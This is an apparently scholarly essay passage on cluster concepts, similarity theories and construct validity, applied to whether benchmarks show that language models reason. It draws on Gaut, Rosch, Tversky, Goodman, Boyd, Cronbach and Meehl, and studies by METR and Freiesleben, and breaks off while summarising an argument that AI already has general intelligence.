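Gaut lists ten features for art: a work may be beautiful, express emotion, challenge the intellect, have a complex and coherent form, convey complex meanings, show an individual point of view, exercise creative imagination, result from great skill, belong to an established artistic form, or come from an intention to make art. He supports the third condition with examples of art that lack one of these features. Picasso's *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* isn't beautiful in the ordinary sense, Aesop's fables don't convey complex meanings, and a ground-breaking work may belong to no established form. He supports the second condition with ancient Egyptian art, which clearly counts as art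 although it shows no concern for individuality, doesn't challenge the intellect and didn't come from any intention to make art.

If none of the ten features is necessary, a work can lack any one of them and still be art. At least eleven combinations are therefore sufficient, the full set and the ten sets that leave one out, and there may be many more. It matters which features a thing has as well as how many, so Gaut's account doesn't set a threshold of, say, six out of ten. A philosophy paper can be intellectually challenging, complex in form and original without being art.

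Aaron Meskin found that the four conditions let in irrelevant features. If "made on a Thursday" is added to Gaut's list, anything with all eleven features is still art, the smaller sets that were enough are still enough, nobody thinks art has to be made on a Thursday, and every artwork still has at least one feature on the list. All four conditions hold, so being made on a Thursday would count towards being art.

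Longworth and Scarantino repair this by listing combinations of features instead of single features. In symbols, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or",

x is a C ⇔ (P ∧ Q ∧ R) ∨ (Q ∧ R ∧ S ∧ T) ∨ (Q ∧ W) ∨ …

Each bracket is a *minimally sufficient* set, meaning that its features are enough together but not if any one is removed. "Made on a Thursday" is never in a bracket, because removing it never makes a difference. Wittgenstein dismissed as playing with words the idea that games have in common at least one feature from a long list. His objection is weaker against this formula, since a thing must have every feature in some bracket to belong. Longworth and Scarantino also drop Gaut's third condition. They see no reason why a feature shouldn't appear in every bracket, as Q does in the three above, which would make it necessary.

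The obvious objection to any cluster account is that somebody made up the list. Valentine describes a rival list by Denis Dutton, who draws twelve criteria for art from standard cases because he thinks Duchamp's readymades and John Cage's silent piece *4'33"* have distracted everyone. Gaut says he is defending the form of the account more than its contents, and would revise the list if someone found a clear counterexample. That is reasonable for a first draft, but it makes the account very hard to refute. If critics can always answer a counterexample by adding a feature, the list records their verdicts about what is art and gives no independent reason for them.

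The threshold is less of a problem. Longworth and Scarantino accept that some combinations are borderline. But others are clear, and a category with disputed borders can still have many undisputed members.

As the one exception to his third condition, Gaut requires a work of art to be the product of an action. In *AI and the Cluster Account of Art*, Helliwell argues that works made with AI could have several of Gaut's ten features, then applies this requirement to them. If making an image with AI doesn't involve the right sort of action, the image isn't art, however many of the other features it has. One necessary condition in a cluster account can therefore decide a case that would seem a matter of degree if judged by the other features alone.

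Kneer (2023) tested whether ordinary people think of art as a cluster concept in two preregistered experiments with 888 participants, using descriptions of paintings and pieces of music. The descriptions varied in whether someone had created the object intentionally, whether it had aesthetic value and whether institutions recognised it as art. None of the three was enough by itself for people to consider an object art, and Kneer concludes that the ordinary concept may well be a cluster. That particular result also fits a traditional definition that requires all three, since each would then be insufficient alone.

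### What makes some members better examples than others

Rosch and Mervis were the first to test whether everyday categories have the structure Wittgenstein described. For each of six common categories, they chose 20 items, ranging from clear examples to doubtful ones. The furniture ranged from chair to telephone, and the weapons included guns, scissors and words. They gave 400 students six items each and asked them to list each item's attributes, with a minute and a half per item, so 20 students described each item. Two judges then removed obvious mistakes and added attributes that students had listed for one item but forgotten for another.

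Rosch and Mervis gave each attribute a weight from 1 to 20, equal to the number of items in the category that had it. An item's family resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' weights, so items with many attributes common in their category scored high. Rosch and Mervis compared the ranking by this score with a ranking from an earlier study, in which people had rated how well each item fitted their idea of the category.

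| Category | Correlation between the two rankings | Attributes shared by the five most typical items | Attributes shared by the five least typical items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicle | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapon | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

The correlations are very high for psychology. Rosch and Mervis also found hardly any attributes that applied to all 20 items in a category. Four of the categories had one such attribute and two had none. Some of these attributes did little to distinguish the category, such as "you eat it", which is true of every fruit but also of bread. Yet people who heard about the experiment insisted that each category must have many common attributes, even when they couldn't name one that survived counterexamples. The last two columns of the table suggest why. People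 who hear "vehicle" may think of cars and trucks, which do have a lot in common, and forget about skates and elevators.

Correlations can't show that shared attributes cause an item to seem typical. Familiarity, for example, might explain both the shared attributes and the typicality. *Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, answers that familiarity matters less than expected, since most of us see rugs as often as tables but still find tables much more typical as furniture. Rosch and Mervis addressed the problem more directly by inventing categories. One consisted of the six strings JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS. No letter appears in all six, but M and Q each appear in five. If each letter is weighted by the number of strings that contain it, the letters in each of the two middle strings add up to 21, and those in each of the two end strings add up to 15.

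Students who learned categories built like this averaged 2.8 errors on the middle strings and 5.5 on the end ones. After practice they also recognised the middle strings faster, in 560 milliseconds compared with 692, and ranked them as better examples. Prior familiarity doesn't explain these differences, because nobody could have known PHMQB better than JXPHM before the experiment. In a follow-up, Rosch and Mervis used strings with equal family resemblance scores but varied how many letters each shared with a rival category. The strings that shared the most letters with the rival were harder to learn and seemed less typical. Good examples of a category therefore share many features with its other members and few with members of rival categories.

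These results helped to establish *prototype theory*, on which people classify a thing by comparing it with a summary of the category's typical members. They count it as a member if it is similar enough, and they usually give typical features more weight. Like the cluster account, this theory lets things belong to a category through different combinations of features, and it makes sense of borderline cases. But it is primarily a theory of how people classify things, which they can do wrongly.

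Longworth and Scarantino add a difficulty that Edouard Machery calls the selection problem. A feature can be about as typical of a category as a feature can be and still have no bearing on whether something belongs to it. For example, works of art are typically by someone whose surname begins with a letter between A and Z.

### Measuring similarity

Applying a threshold requires a measure of similarity, and the psychologist Amos Tversky supplied one that many researchers still use. Most earlier models treated things as points in a space and the distance between them as their dissimilarity. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, objected that similarity doesn't behave like distance. Distance is the same in both directions, but people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. A detour is also never shorter than the direct route, so two things very near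 a third can't be very far from each other. Tversky gave a counterexample from the Cold War, in which Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica isn't similar to Russia at all.

His *contrast model* treats each thing as a set of features. If A is the set of features of thing a, and B is the set of features of thing b, then the similarity of a to b is

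S(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A).

A∩B contains the features that both a and b have, A−B those that only a has, and B−A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and in the simplest case it counts them. The nonnegative weights θ, α and β set how much each part matters. Shared features raise the similarity, and unshared features lower it.

The formula accounts for the North Korean case. Swapping a and b and subtracting gives

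S(a,b) − S(b,a) = (α − β) × [f(B−A) − f(A−B)].

This is positive if people pay more attention to the distinctive features of the thing they are asking about (α > β) and b has the more prominent distinctive features, as China did for most of the people Tversky had in mind.

The weights can also change which of two things is more similar to a third. Suppose a paradigm case p has ten features. Thing a has seven of them, along with six features that p lacks. Thing b has only five of the ten but no features of its own. If f counts features, then

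S(a,p) = 7θ − 6α − 3β,

S(b,p) = 5θ − 0α − 5β.

With θ = 1 and the other weights at zero, only shared features matter, and a is more similar to p than b is, by 7 to 5. With all three weights at 1 and the same a, b and p, a scores −2 and b scores 0, so b is more similar.

A checklist of p's ten features would not reveal this, because it counts the features that a shares with p and those that a lacks, but omits the six that only a has. Similarly, a checklist that evaluators draw up from human abilities leaves out anything that a machine does and people don't.

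Changing f has a similar effect. Suppose Cuba shares three geographical features with Jamaica and two political features with Russia. If only shared features matter and each counts as 1, Jamaica is more similar to Cuba, by 3 to 2. A diplomat who counts each political feature as 2 will find Russia more similar, by 4 to 3.

Tversky acknowledged that people know a great many things about any object, and that they extract a short list of features relevant to the task before they compare two objects. His theory begins after that step, so a test of it also tests whether the researcher has chosen the right features. *On the similarity of features*, a later critique, argues that people pick out features by judging similarities. We have to see two noses as alike before "has that sort of nose" can become a feature that two faces share. If this is right, a formula that starts from features can't fully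 explain similarity, though it may still predict people's judgments quite well.

### Why counting shared properties is not enough

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had attacked the notion of similarity a few years earlier in "Seven Strictures on Similarity". He argued that calling two things similar means almost nothing until one adds in what respect. If similarity means having some property in common, any two things are similar. Counting common properties doesn't help, since there are far too many of them, and weighting them by importance makes the result depend on who is comparing and why. Goodman's example is luggage at an airport. A bystander might group the bags by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by destination and owner, but none of these groupings establishes which bags are really alike.

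Satosi Watanabe turned the point about counting into a theorem, which he named after the ugly duckling. Suppose there are three distinguishable birds, two swans and a duckling, and every way of grouping them counts as a property that the members of the group share. Three birds can form eight groups, including the empty one. The two swans are together in two of these, the group that contains just the pair and the group that contains all three birds. The duckling and either swan are also together in two. In general, n things form 2ⁿ groups, and any two of them are together in 2ⁿ⁻² of these. If every property counts equally, any two different things are as similar as any other two, so an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as another swan is.

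Whether a group seems contrived depends on which properties our language has simple words for, and logic and counting give no reason to prefer one language over another. The swans are both white, and the second swan and the duckling both have black bills, but the first swan and the duckling share only the property of being *not both white and black-billed*. Suppose a language had a simple word for that property, "blick", and a simple word for "white", but none for "black-billed". Its speakers could still describe the black-billed birds as those that are *not both white and blick*, and they would consider black-billedness the contrived property.

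The theorem holds only when all properties count equally, whereas Tversky's f gives them different weights. Rosch and Mervis found that the attributes some people list can predict other people's judgments of typicality. Goodman's argument is therefore compatible with using similarity in psychology, where researchers can measure the weights that people use, but it does show that resemblance alone cannot justify putting something in a category. The justification must also explain why these features count and the others don't, and more resemblance can't explain that.

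Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman (1983) asked people to rate examples of categories that have strict definitions, such as odd numbers. People rated some odd numbers as better examples than others, even though they agreed that a number is either odd or not. To most of us, 3 seems a better odd number than 447, although 447 fully meets the definition. If typicality varies even in a category with a strict definition, its variation among vehicles or weapons can't show that those categories lack one.

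Rosch and Mervis also looked for common attributes and found almost none. This evidence is not conclusive either, because the attributes students can write down in 90 seconds may not include whatever unites a category, just as a person could describe a glass of water at length without mentioning hydrogen. Some psychologists have therefore suggested that a concept has two parts, a core that determines what belongs and a rougher procedure for recognising members quickly. Typicality would then be evidence about the recognition procedure.

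Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin (1985) responded to Goodman's question by arguing that people use their theories about the world to select the features that matter. If a party guest jumps into the swimming pool with his clothes on, we may well conclude that he is drunk because that would explain what he did, even though jumping into pools while dressed isn't on anyone's list of the typical features of drunk people. Similarly, someone who knows some biology groups whales with cows, although whales look much more like sharks, because warm blood and milk reveal more about how an animal works than its shape does.

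That gives a reason for the weights, but the reason is only as good as the theory. A theory of which features matter can make a classification coherent without making it correct, as it did for people who classified whales as fish. So we also need to know whether the features are connected in the world or only in the theory.

### Features that something holds together

Richard Boyd, a philosopher of science, argued that many scientific categories are *homeostatic property clusters*. In physiology, homeostasis is the way a body keeps its temperature and chemistry steady. A homeostatic property cluster is a group of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Either some of the properties help to bring about the others, or an underlying cause produces them all.

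A biological species is the standard example. Robins have red breasts, build nests, sing and lay blue or bluish eggs. These features occur together because robins descend from common ancestors, breed with one another and develop in similar ways. No single feature is necessary, since a robin that can't sing is still a robin. Some animals may neither clearly belong to a species nor clearly fall outside it, especially while one species is splitting into two. This resembles Gaut's account of art, but Gaut's features count towards being art because of what the concept means. On Boyd's view, we have to discover which features belong to the cluster, and we can be wrong about them. This gives him a better answer to the complaint that somebody made up the list. A list of robin features is correct if it matches what the mechanism produces, so it excludes unrelated facts such as the day of the week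 a robin was first seen.

The mechanism also explains why we can infer some properties from others. If we found a bird with a robin's plumage and song on an unexplored island, we would expect it to lay robin's eggs even if we hadn't seen any. The plumage and song are evidence that the bird has a robin's ancestry and development, which also lead to the eggs. We infer the cause from the features we observe, and then infer another of its effects.

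Mere co-occurrence doesn't support the inference in the same way. Imagine a library where all 1,000 red books contain poetry, because a donor who liked poetry also liked red. A reader there can infer poetry from a red cover without error, but would be foolish to try this in the next town's library. Although the sample is large and the correlation perfect, we need to know about the donor to judge how far the pattern extends. If we know what caused a pattern in one population, we can work out where else to expect it, but without that knowledge even a high correlation may hold only where someone measured it.

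A small calculation shows how this works for a feature that nobody has yet checked. Suppose that 90% of things with a certain mechanism have the feature, and only 20% of things without it do. Suppose also that once we know whether a thing has the mechanism, its other features tell us nothing more about this one. Write m for the probability that the thing has the mechanism, given the features we have already seen. The probability that it has the unchecked feature is then

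0.9 × m + 0.2 × (1 − m).

In a familiar population, almost nothing shows the other features without the mechanism, so m might be 0.99, and the unchecked feature has a probability of about 89%. If something made by a different process has exactly the same observed features, we might think there is only a 30% chance that it has the right kind of mechanism. The probability of the unchecked feature then falls to 41%.

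When something made differently shows part of a cluster, we have to ask what produced that part. A wooden decoy has the shape and colouring of a duck because a hunter copied the features a passing duck would notice. It has none of the cluster's other features, and checking more of its visible ones would only confirm that he copied them well. Dolphins and sharks, in contrast, have similar outlines because both have to move fast through water. We can infer a good deal about how an animal swims from such an outline, whatever its ancestry, but we can't infer that it has gills. Things with different histories can share just one of the causes behind a cluster, and then we can infer only the features that the shared cause explains.

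The same question arises for language models, which learned to explain, argue and apologise in writing from what people have written. Training might have given them something that connects these activities to understanding and honesty, as something does in people, or it might have produced the written part of the cluster by another route. We can't tell which from the resemblance in writing, because we would expect it either way. Freiesleben's warning about the expectations that come with the word "reasons" applies here, since we formed those expectations on people, who share a mechanism. But a different origin doesn't have to mean a different mechanism, just as dolphins swim well with a shape they didn't inherit from sharks.

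Boyd doesn't say how alike two mechanisms must be to count as the same. Birds and bats fly by the same mechanism if we describe it coarsely, as pushing air down with wings, but a wing of feathers and a wing of skin are quite different in detail. Someone has to choose a level of description, and the choice may depend on what they want to explain. That would bring back a little of the relativity Goodman described, but much less than he had in mind, because once we have said which further properties we want to predict, whether a mechanism produces them is a matter of fact.

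The account also doesn't fit every category. Chemists can define gold by the number of protons in its atoms, so they don't need a cluster of properties to define it. Games may have no common mechanism, in which case learning that something is a game tells us little else about it.

### Two things with seven features out of ten

An ancient Egyptian statue has at least six of Gaut's ten features: beauty, emotional expression, a complex form, complex meaning, great skill and membership of an established artistic form. If we also grant it creative imagination, it has seven. Hardly anyone would call an exceptionally well-written philosophy paper art, but it could also have seven of the features: beauty, a complex form, complex meaning, great skill, creative imagination, intellectual challenge and an individual point of view.

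If all ten features were necessary, as in a traditional definition, neither the paper nor the statue would count as art. A shorter definition, such as "a skilful work in an established artistic form", would include the statue and exclude the paper, but it would make the other features irrelevant. Wittgenstein would probably have seen no problem to solve, because we call the statue art and not the paper, and a customs office that needs a firmer rule for taxing imports can make one.

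On the cluster account, whether a thing qualifies depends on which seven features it has. There are 120 ways to choose seven features from ten, and Gaut can say that the statue's set is sufficient and the paper's isn't. Both answers are right, but unless he can explain why one set is enough, he is only reporting what we already thought.

A prototype theorist who gave each feature the same weight would have to treat the statue and the paper alike. She could separate them by giving more weight to emotional expression and artistic form than to intellectual challenge and point of view. Or she could follow Tversky and count the paper's footnotes and numbered premises against it, since paradigm works of art lack them. Goodman would ask where she got the weights. If she chose them because they give the right answer about statues and papers, they can't also be her evidence for that answer. Murphy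 and Medin would expect her to have a theory of what art is for, and that theory would need its own support.

Boyd's account is more useful for predicting features that nobody has checked than for deciding what to call the statue. Suppose the ten features are things that competent reasoners do, and a person has shown seven of them. We can be fairly confident that she has the other three, because we have long experience of people, and whatever connects these abilities in most people probably connects them in her. If a machine has shown the same seven, we may have little idea how likely the other three are until we test for them or find out what produced the seven.

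## When a test measures the property it is named after

To count how many features of a reasoner a machine has, in practice we have to test for each one, and a test called "planning" may measure something else. Psychologists call a property that has to be inferred from test results a *construct*, and they have argued since the 1950s about what gives a test construct validity.

### Tests that predict an outcome

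An employer who asks job applicants to rearrange blocks wants to know who will do the job well. She can check the test by comparing scores with later job performance. A test has *criterion validity* to the degree that its scores predict an outcome like this, and she can establish that without any theory of what the test measures.

SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark of 500 problems from real open-source software projects. A model proposes a change to the code, and automated tests decide whether the change solves the problem. A score of 60% means that the model's changes passed the tests for 60% of the problems, which doesn't necessarily mean that it can resolve 60% of such problems in practice. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the scores with the judgment of maintainers, the people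 who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the changes had passed the automated tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each one.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% would get an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automated scores, and METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

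Some of the rejected changes were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem. METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Newer models may do better. The gap also doesn't show that the benchmark ranks models wrongly, since a test can overstate every model's ability and still identify the best one.

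Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that programmers often write them to check one particular fix, so they may reject other correct ones. METR looked for this error in a small sample and found it in 1 of 27 problems.

The maintainers are not a perfect standard either, since they rejected almost a third of the changes their own projects had accepted. A test of reasoning is harder to check, because reasoning is not an outcome that can be observed later, as the acceptance of a change is.

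### A network of expected relations

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe an imaginary psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as rigid because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. If a new test of rigidity disagrees with ratings like this, a psychologist has no reason to trust the ratings over the test.

Their solution is to define a construct by its place in a *nomological network*, a system of laws that connect constructs with one another and with observable things. The laws may be statistical, such as "anxious people tend to sweat more under threat", and at least some must involve observable things. We learn what anxiety is by discovering more of the laws that involve it. A test measures anxiety, as far as anyone can tell, if its scores fit these laws.

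In an invented example, students' scores on test X correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect positive relation and 0 is none.) X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might instead measure academic ambition, since failing matters more to ambitious students. Further studies find that X correlates at 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by people who know the students and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. They find almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which we would expect to go with ambition. These near-zero correlations are as useful as the others because they are evidence against the ambition explanation.

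Cronbach and Meehl give successful predictions more weight when they cover very different kinds of behaviour than when the same number cover similar kinds. When a prediction fails, the test may be bad, the theoretical network linking the property to behaviour may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. A researcher can't tell which from the failure alone, and one who responds by changing the network needs fresh data to test the new version.

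A test can also turn out to measure a property better than the standard it was first checked against. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot. The readings then proved more consistent than touch, and a theory of heat explained why, so we now trust thermometers over touch. Similarly, we could start with our rough sense of which answers show reasoning and later use better tests to correct it.

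On this account, anyone who claims that a model reasons must say which network gives "reasoning" its meaning and show that the test scores fit that network. Readers who reject the network can reject the conclusion. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open attacks, while another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces one that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the other that it doesn't.

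### Convergent and discriminant evidence

A test has *convergent* evidence when it correlates with other measures of the same construct or related ones, and *discriminant* evidence when it correlates only weakly with measures of things the theory treats as separate. Suppose a tester gives 40 models three reasoning tests, a test of working memory (keeping information available while using it) and a test of format-following (giving answers in a required layout). She expects the reasoning tests to correlate well with one another and with working memory, but hardly at all with format-following.

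| | Sequences | Syllogisms | Planning | Working memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 0.72 | | | |
| Planning | 0.50 | 0.45 | | |
| Working memory | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 | |
| Format-following | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The planning test passes the convergent check, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.45 with the other reasoning tests, but fails the discriminant check because its correlation with format-following is 0.80. Perhaps the scorer accepts only plans in a strict layout. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two scores have in common, so planning scores share 64% (0.80²) of their variation with format-following. If the tester doesn't count format-following as part of reasoning, at most 36% of the variation in planning scores can reflect reasoning. Cronbach and Meehl set limits in the same way for a creativity test that correlates with knowledge of arithmetic.

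The test may still be worth repairing. Holding format-following constant, the correlation between planning and sequences is

(0.50 − 0.12 × 0.80) / √((1 − 0.12²) × (1 − 0.80²)) ≈ 0.68,

which is higher than the original 0.50. Apparently the test does pick up something that the sequences test also measures, and the strict layout was obscuring it. If the tester dropped planning altogether, her remaining tests would *under-represent* reasoning, meaning that they would leave out part of what the word covers. She would do better to let models write their plans however they like.

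She also needs more models. With 40, a measured correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true value from about −0.20 to 0.42, and the range is wider if many of the models are closely related. The rankings that Desai and colleagues compared show that real benchmarks can fail these checks badly.

### Arguments from a score to a conclusion

Samuel Messick, writing in 1989, and later Michael Kane treated validity as a matter of how well the evidence supports the conclusions that people draw from a score. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt this argument-based account to machine learning. They write the basic idea as

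M(F) ∧ A → I,

where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for the extra assumptions and I for the inference that someone wants to draw. A user of the scores states the inference, lists the assumptions it needs, gathers evidence for and against each one, and then cuts the inference back to what the evidence supports.

Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that computer-vision researchers used for years to measure progress in classifying images. A model's error rate on ImageNet can be taken as its error rate at classifying images in general only if the rate would hold for new photographs of the same kind and on other image benchmarks, and if ImageNet's 1,000 classes and scoring rule capture what classifying images involves. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on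 the new photographs, but their ranking hardly changed. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore drop the claim about absolute error rates and keep a more modest one about which models are better.

Kane compared the steps in an argument that a test measures a particular property to the spans of a bridge, where one failed span is enough to close the bridge. Reynolds objected to chaining inferences because two steps may each be sound and still not connect.

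On this account, anyone who wants to say that a model reasons must first state what they want to conclude. "It will solve new puzzles of this kind" needs much less support than "it can check insurance claims". Freiesleben and Zezulka say that claims about abilities such as reasoning also need a theory of the ability and test items that sample the behaviour the theory connects with it. If the score will guide a decision, the user must also consider the advantages and disadvantages of acting on it, whether using it is fair to different groups of people, and what wider effects its use might have.

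This is good practice for anyone about to rely on a model. But someone who only wants to know whether a test measures reasoning may feel that it doesn't answer their question. A hospital can misuse an accurate thermometer without making it less accurate. Kane separates the meaning of a score from its use, but his account relies mostly on the user's own theory to explain what reasoning is.

### The property as a cause

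*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring a property if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. For example, a mercury thermometer measures temperature because warmth makes the mercury expand.

This definition does not involve correlation, and leg length shows why someone might want to leave it out. Most people's left and right legs are almost the same length, so tape measurements of left legs correlate very highly with the length of right legs. They are still measurements of left legs, which matters when someone has an artificial left leg, because its length may be a very poor estimate of the right leg's length.

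By this standard, a score justifies the claim "this model reasons" only if reasoning is a property the model has and the score depends on it. A score that comes from memorised answers, which section two called mimics of an ability, doesn't meet the standard, whatever it correlates with. Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to study how the property produces the score rather than how the property relates to other properties.

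Borsboom also doubted that psychologists have the kind of networks Cronbach and Meehl described. In his doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, he contrasts the precise systems of physics with psychology's loose connections between loosely defined notions, which he calls "nomological sketchwork". Such a sketch allows too many interpretations to determine what a word like "intelligence" means.

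### Freiesleben's case for networks

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben considers all three accounts and argues that the network account suits language models best. He begins with the causal account, which requires reasoning to exist inside the model. Researchers who study how language models work internally have found mechanisms for narrow functions such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but nothing comparable for reasoning as a whole. A defender of the causal account could conclude that nobody should attribute reasoning to these models. Freiesleben thinks this is too strict, because people need words for abilities to describe and predict what models do.

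If the defender instead identifies a model's reasoning with its behaviour on reasoning tasks, the account can appeal only to correlations, because behaviour on one task doesn't cause behaviour on another. It then ends up much like the network account. Freiesleben objects that the argument-based account offers little help in saying what reasoning is, and he notes that Kane himself expected theoretical properties to need a network. The network gives "reasoning" a meaning without requiring anyone to find reasoning inside the model. It is also easier to test on language models than on people, because people get tired of taking tests, while an evaluator can run the same model on as many benchmarks as she likes.

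A defender of the causal account might reply that evaluators can collect evidence about what a score depends on without finding a mechanism for reasoning. Harding and Sharadin's test for whether a model is trying to do a task provides some evidence of this kind.

Freiesleben's procedure for building a benchmark has four stages, which he applies to reasoning.

1. The designer specifies the network. Freiesleben starts from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely accepted account of human mental abilities. It has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them and a general factor at the top. Reasoning covers tasks such as continuing sequences, solving syllogisms and planning. It should go with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.
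2. She builds a benchmark for each task. Items such as "1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, ?" should represent the whole range of sequence problems and be new to the models. The scores should agree with those from other sequence benchmarks, and should predict success at any practical work for which people will use them.
3. She combines the task scores into a weighted average for reasoning, does the same for the other abilities, and checks whether the correlations across many models match the network.
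4. If they don't match, she revises the benchmarks or the network and tries again. If they do, the benchmark measures reasoning relative to that network.

Borsboom and his co-authors objected to this sort of proposal in 2004, writing that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Freiesleben quotes them and replies that if reasoning has a causal structure, it will produce correlations, so a good fit with the network is at least necessary. If it has none, the fit still gives some justification for describing models in the vocabulary of human psychology.

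Each half of the reply has a weakness. If every model gets nearly every question right, the scores barely vary and can't correlate much, even if all the models reason well. And a correlation describes a group of models, so it doesn't by itself show that a particular model reasons. A new model with unusual training may break a pattern that held for the previous fifty.

A defender of networks can accept much of this, because Cronbach and Meehl never limited the evidence to correlations. They recommended watching how people arrive at their answers and testing them again after an experimental change. If coaching raises pupils' test scores but not their schoolwork, for instance, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. An evaluator could likewise train a model on benchmark-style questions and see whether its other work improves. Such experiments provide evidence about causes that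 fits into a network. The two accounts differ more on what validity is than on how to look for it.

The use of a theory about human minds is harder to defend. Freiesleben chooses it partly because people will understand "reasoning" in the human sense, so the technical meaning should stay close to that. He expects that the network for language models may eventually look different. Some studies suggest that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, two abilities that go together in people. If evaluators remove the link between them, they change what "reasoning" means and mislead readers who expect a good reasoner to keep track of a long problem. If they keep the link, they have to conclude that the tests are faulty or that the models don't reason in the human sense.

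Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first. That is sensible while so many are poor, but evaluators who always did so could never discover that the human theory doesn't fit. Even in psychology, according to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test their measures against a network, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

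### What benchmark designers report

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how designers of language-model benchmarks deal with validity. The review began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each paper, a reviewer answered 21 questions about the property the designers wanted to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

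Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the property, but almost half of those definitions were of contested properties, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% drew their items only from easily obtained datasets. About a fifth required answers in a structured format, the requirement that caused the problem with the planning test in the invented table. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured the intended property, and 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar properties.

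These figures describe what designers reported, and a benchmark may be valid even if its paper never discusses validity. The 53.4% is generous, since it includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Two reviewers separately read 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences.

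Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define the property and its parts, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose items that represent the whole task, and explain the limits of any data they reuse. They also recommend checking whether models have seen the questions in training, reporting statistical uncertainty, analysing models' errors, and arguing explicitly that the benchmark measures the property.

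Reusing human exams shows why the choice of items matters. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A benchmark built from these questions under-represents calculation with large numbers, and a high score would not predict success at that kind of calculation.

Bean and colleagues also apply their recommendations to GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics word problems. Its designers presented it as a way to study informal reasoning, and said that its difficulty comes from combining reading comprehension with logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues suggest measuring the demand for each skill separately. They also suggest letting models answer with a mathematical expression for the scorer to evaluate, so that an arithmetic error doesn't count as a failure of reasoning. They judge GSM8K a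 generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics problems, but want its designers to be clearer about how much the scores reveal about logical reasoning.

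## How far accumulated passes raise the probability of a property

Even a well-made test will sometimes pass a system that lacks the property it tests for. People who credit AI systems with broad abilities therefore tend to cite many passes together, as Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) do for general intelligence in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the sentence their argument most depends on: "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates." That is true, but further passes can keep adding evidence or soon add little, and we can't tell which from the number of passes.

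### The argument from accumulating evidence

The article is a comment in the journal *Nature* by four researchers from philosophy, linguistics and computer science. Its argument has five premises.

1. General intelligence is, informally, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. It takes breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth within each. It has no exact threshold, but there are clear cases: humans have it and a pocket calculator doesn't.
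2. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like way of working or superhuman performance. It doesn't require a body or goals of one's own either.
3. We attribute it to other people because of their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads.
4. We should hold machines to the same standard.
5. By that standard, current language models have already supplied more evidence than we ask of people.

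Chen and his co-authors conclude that language models have general intelligence insofar as individual people do.

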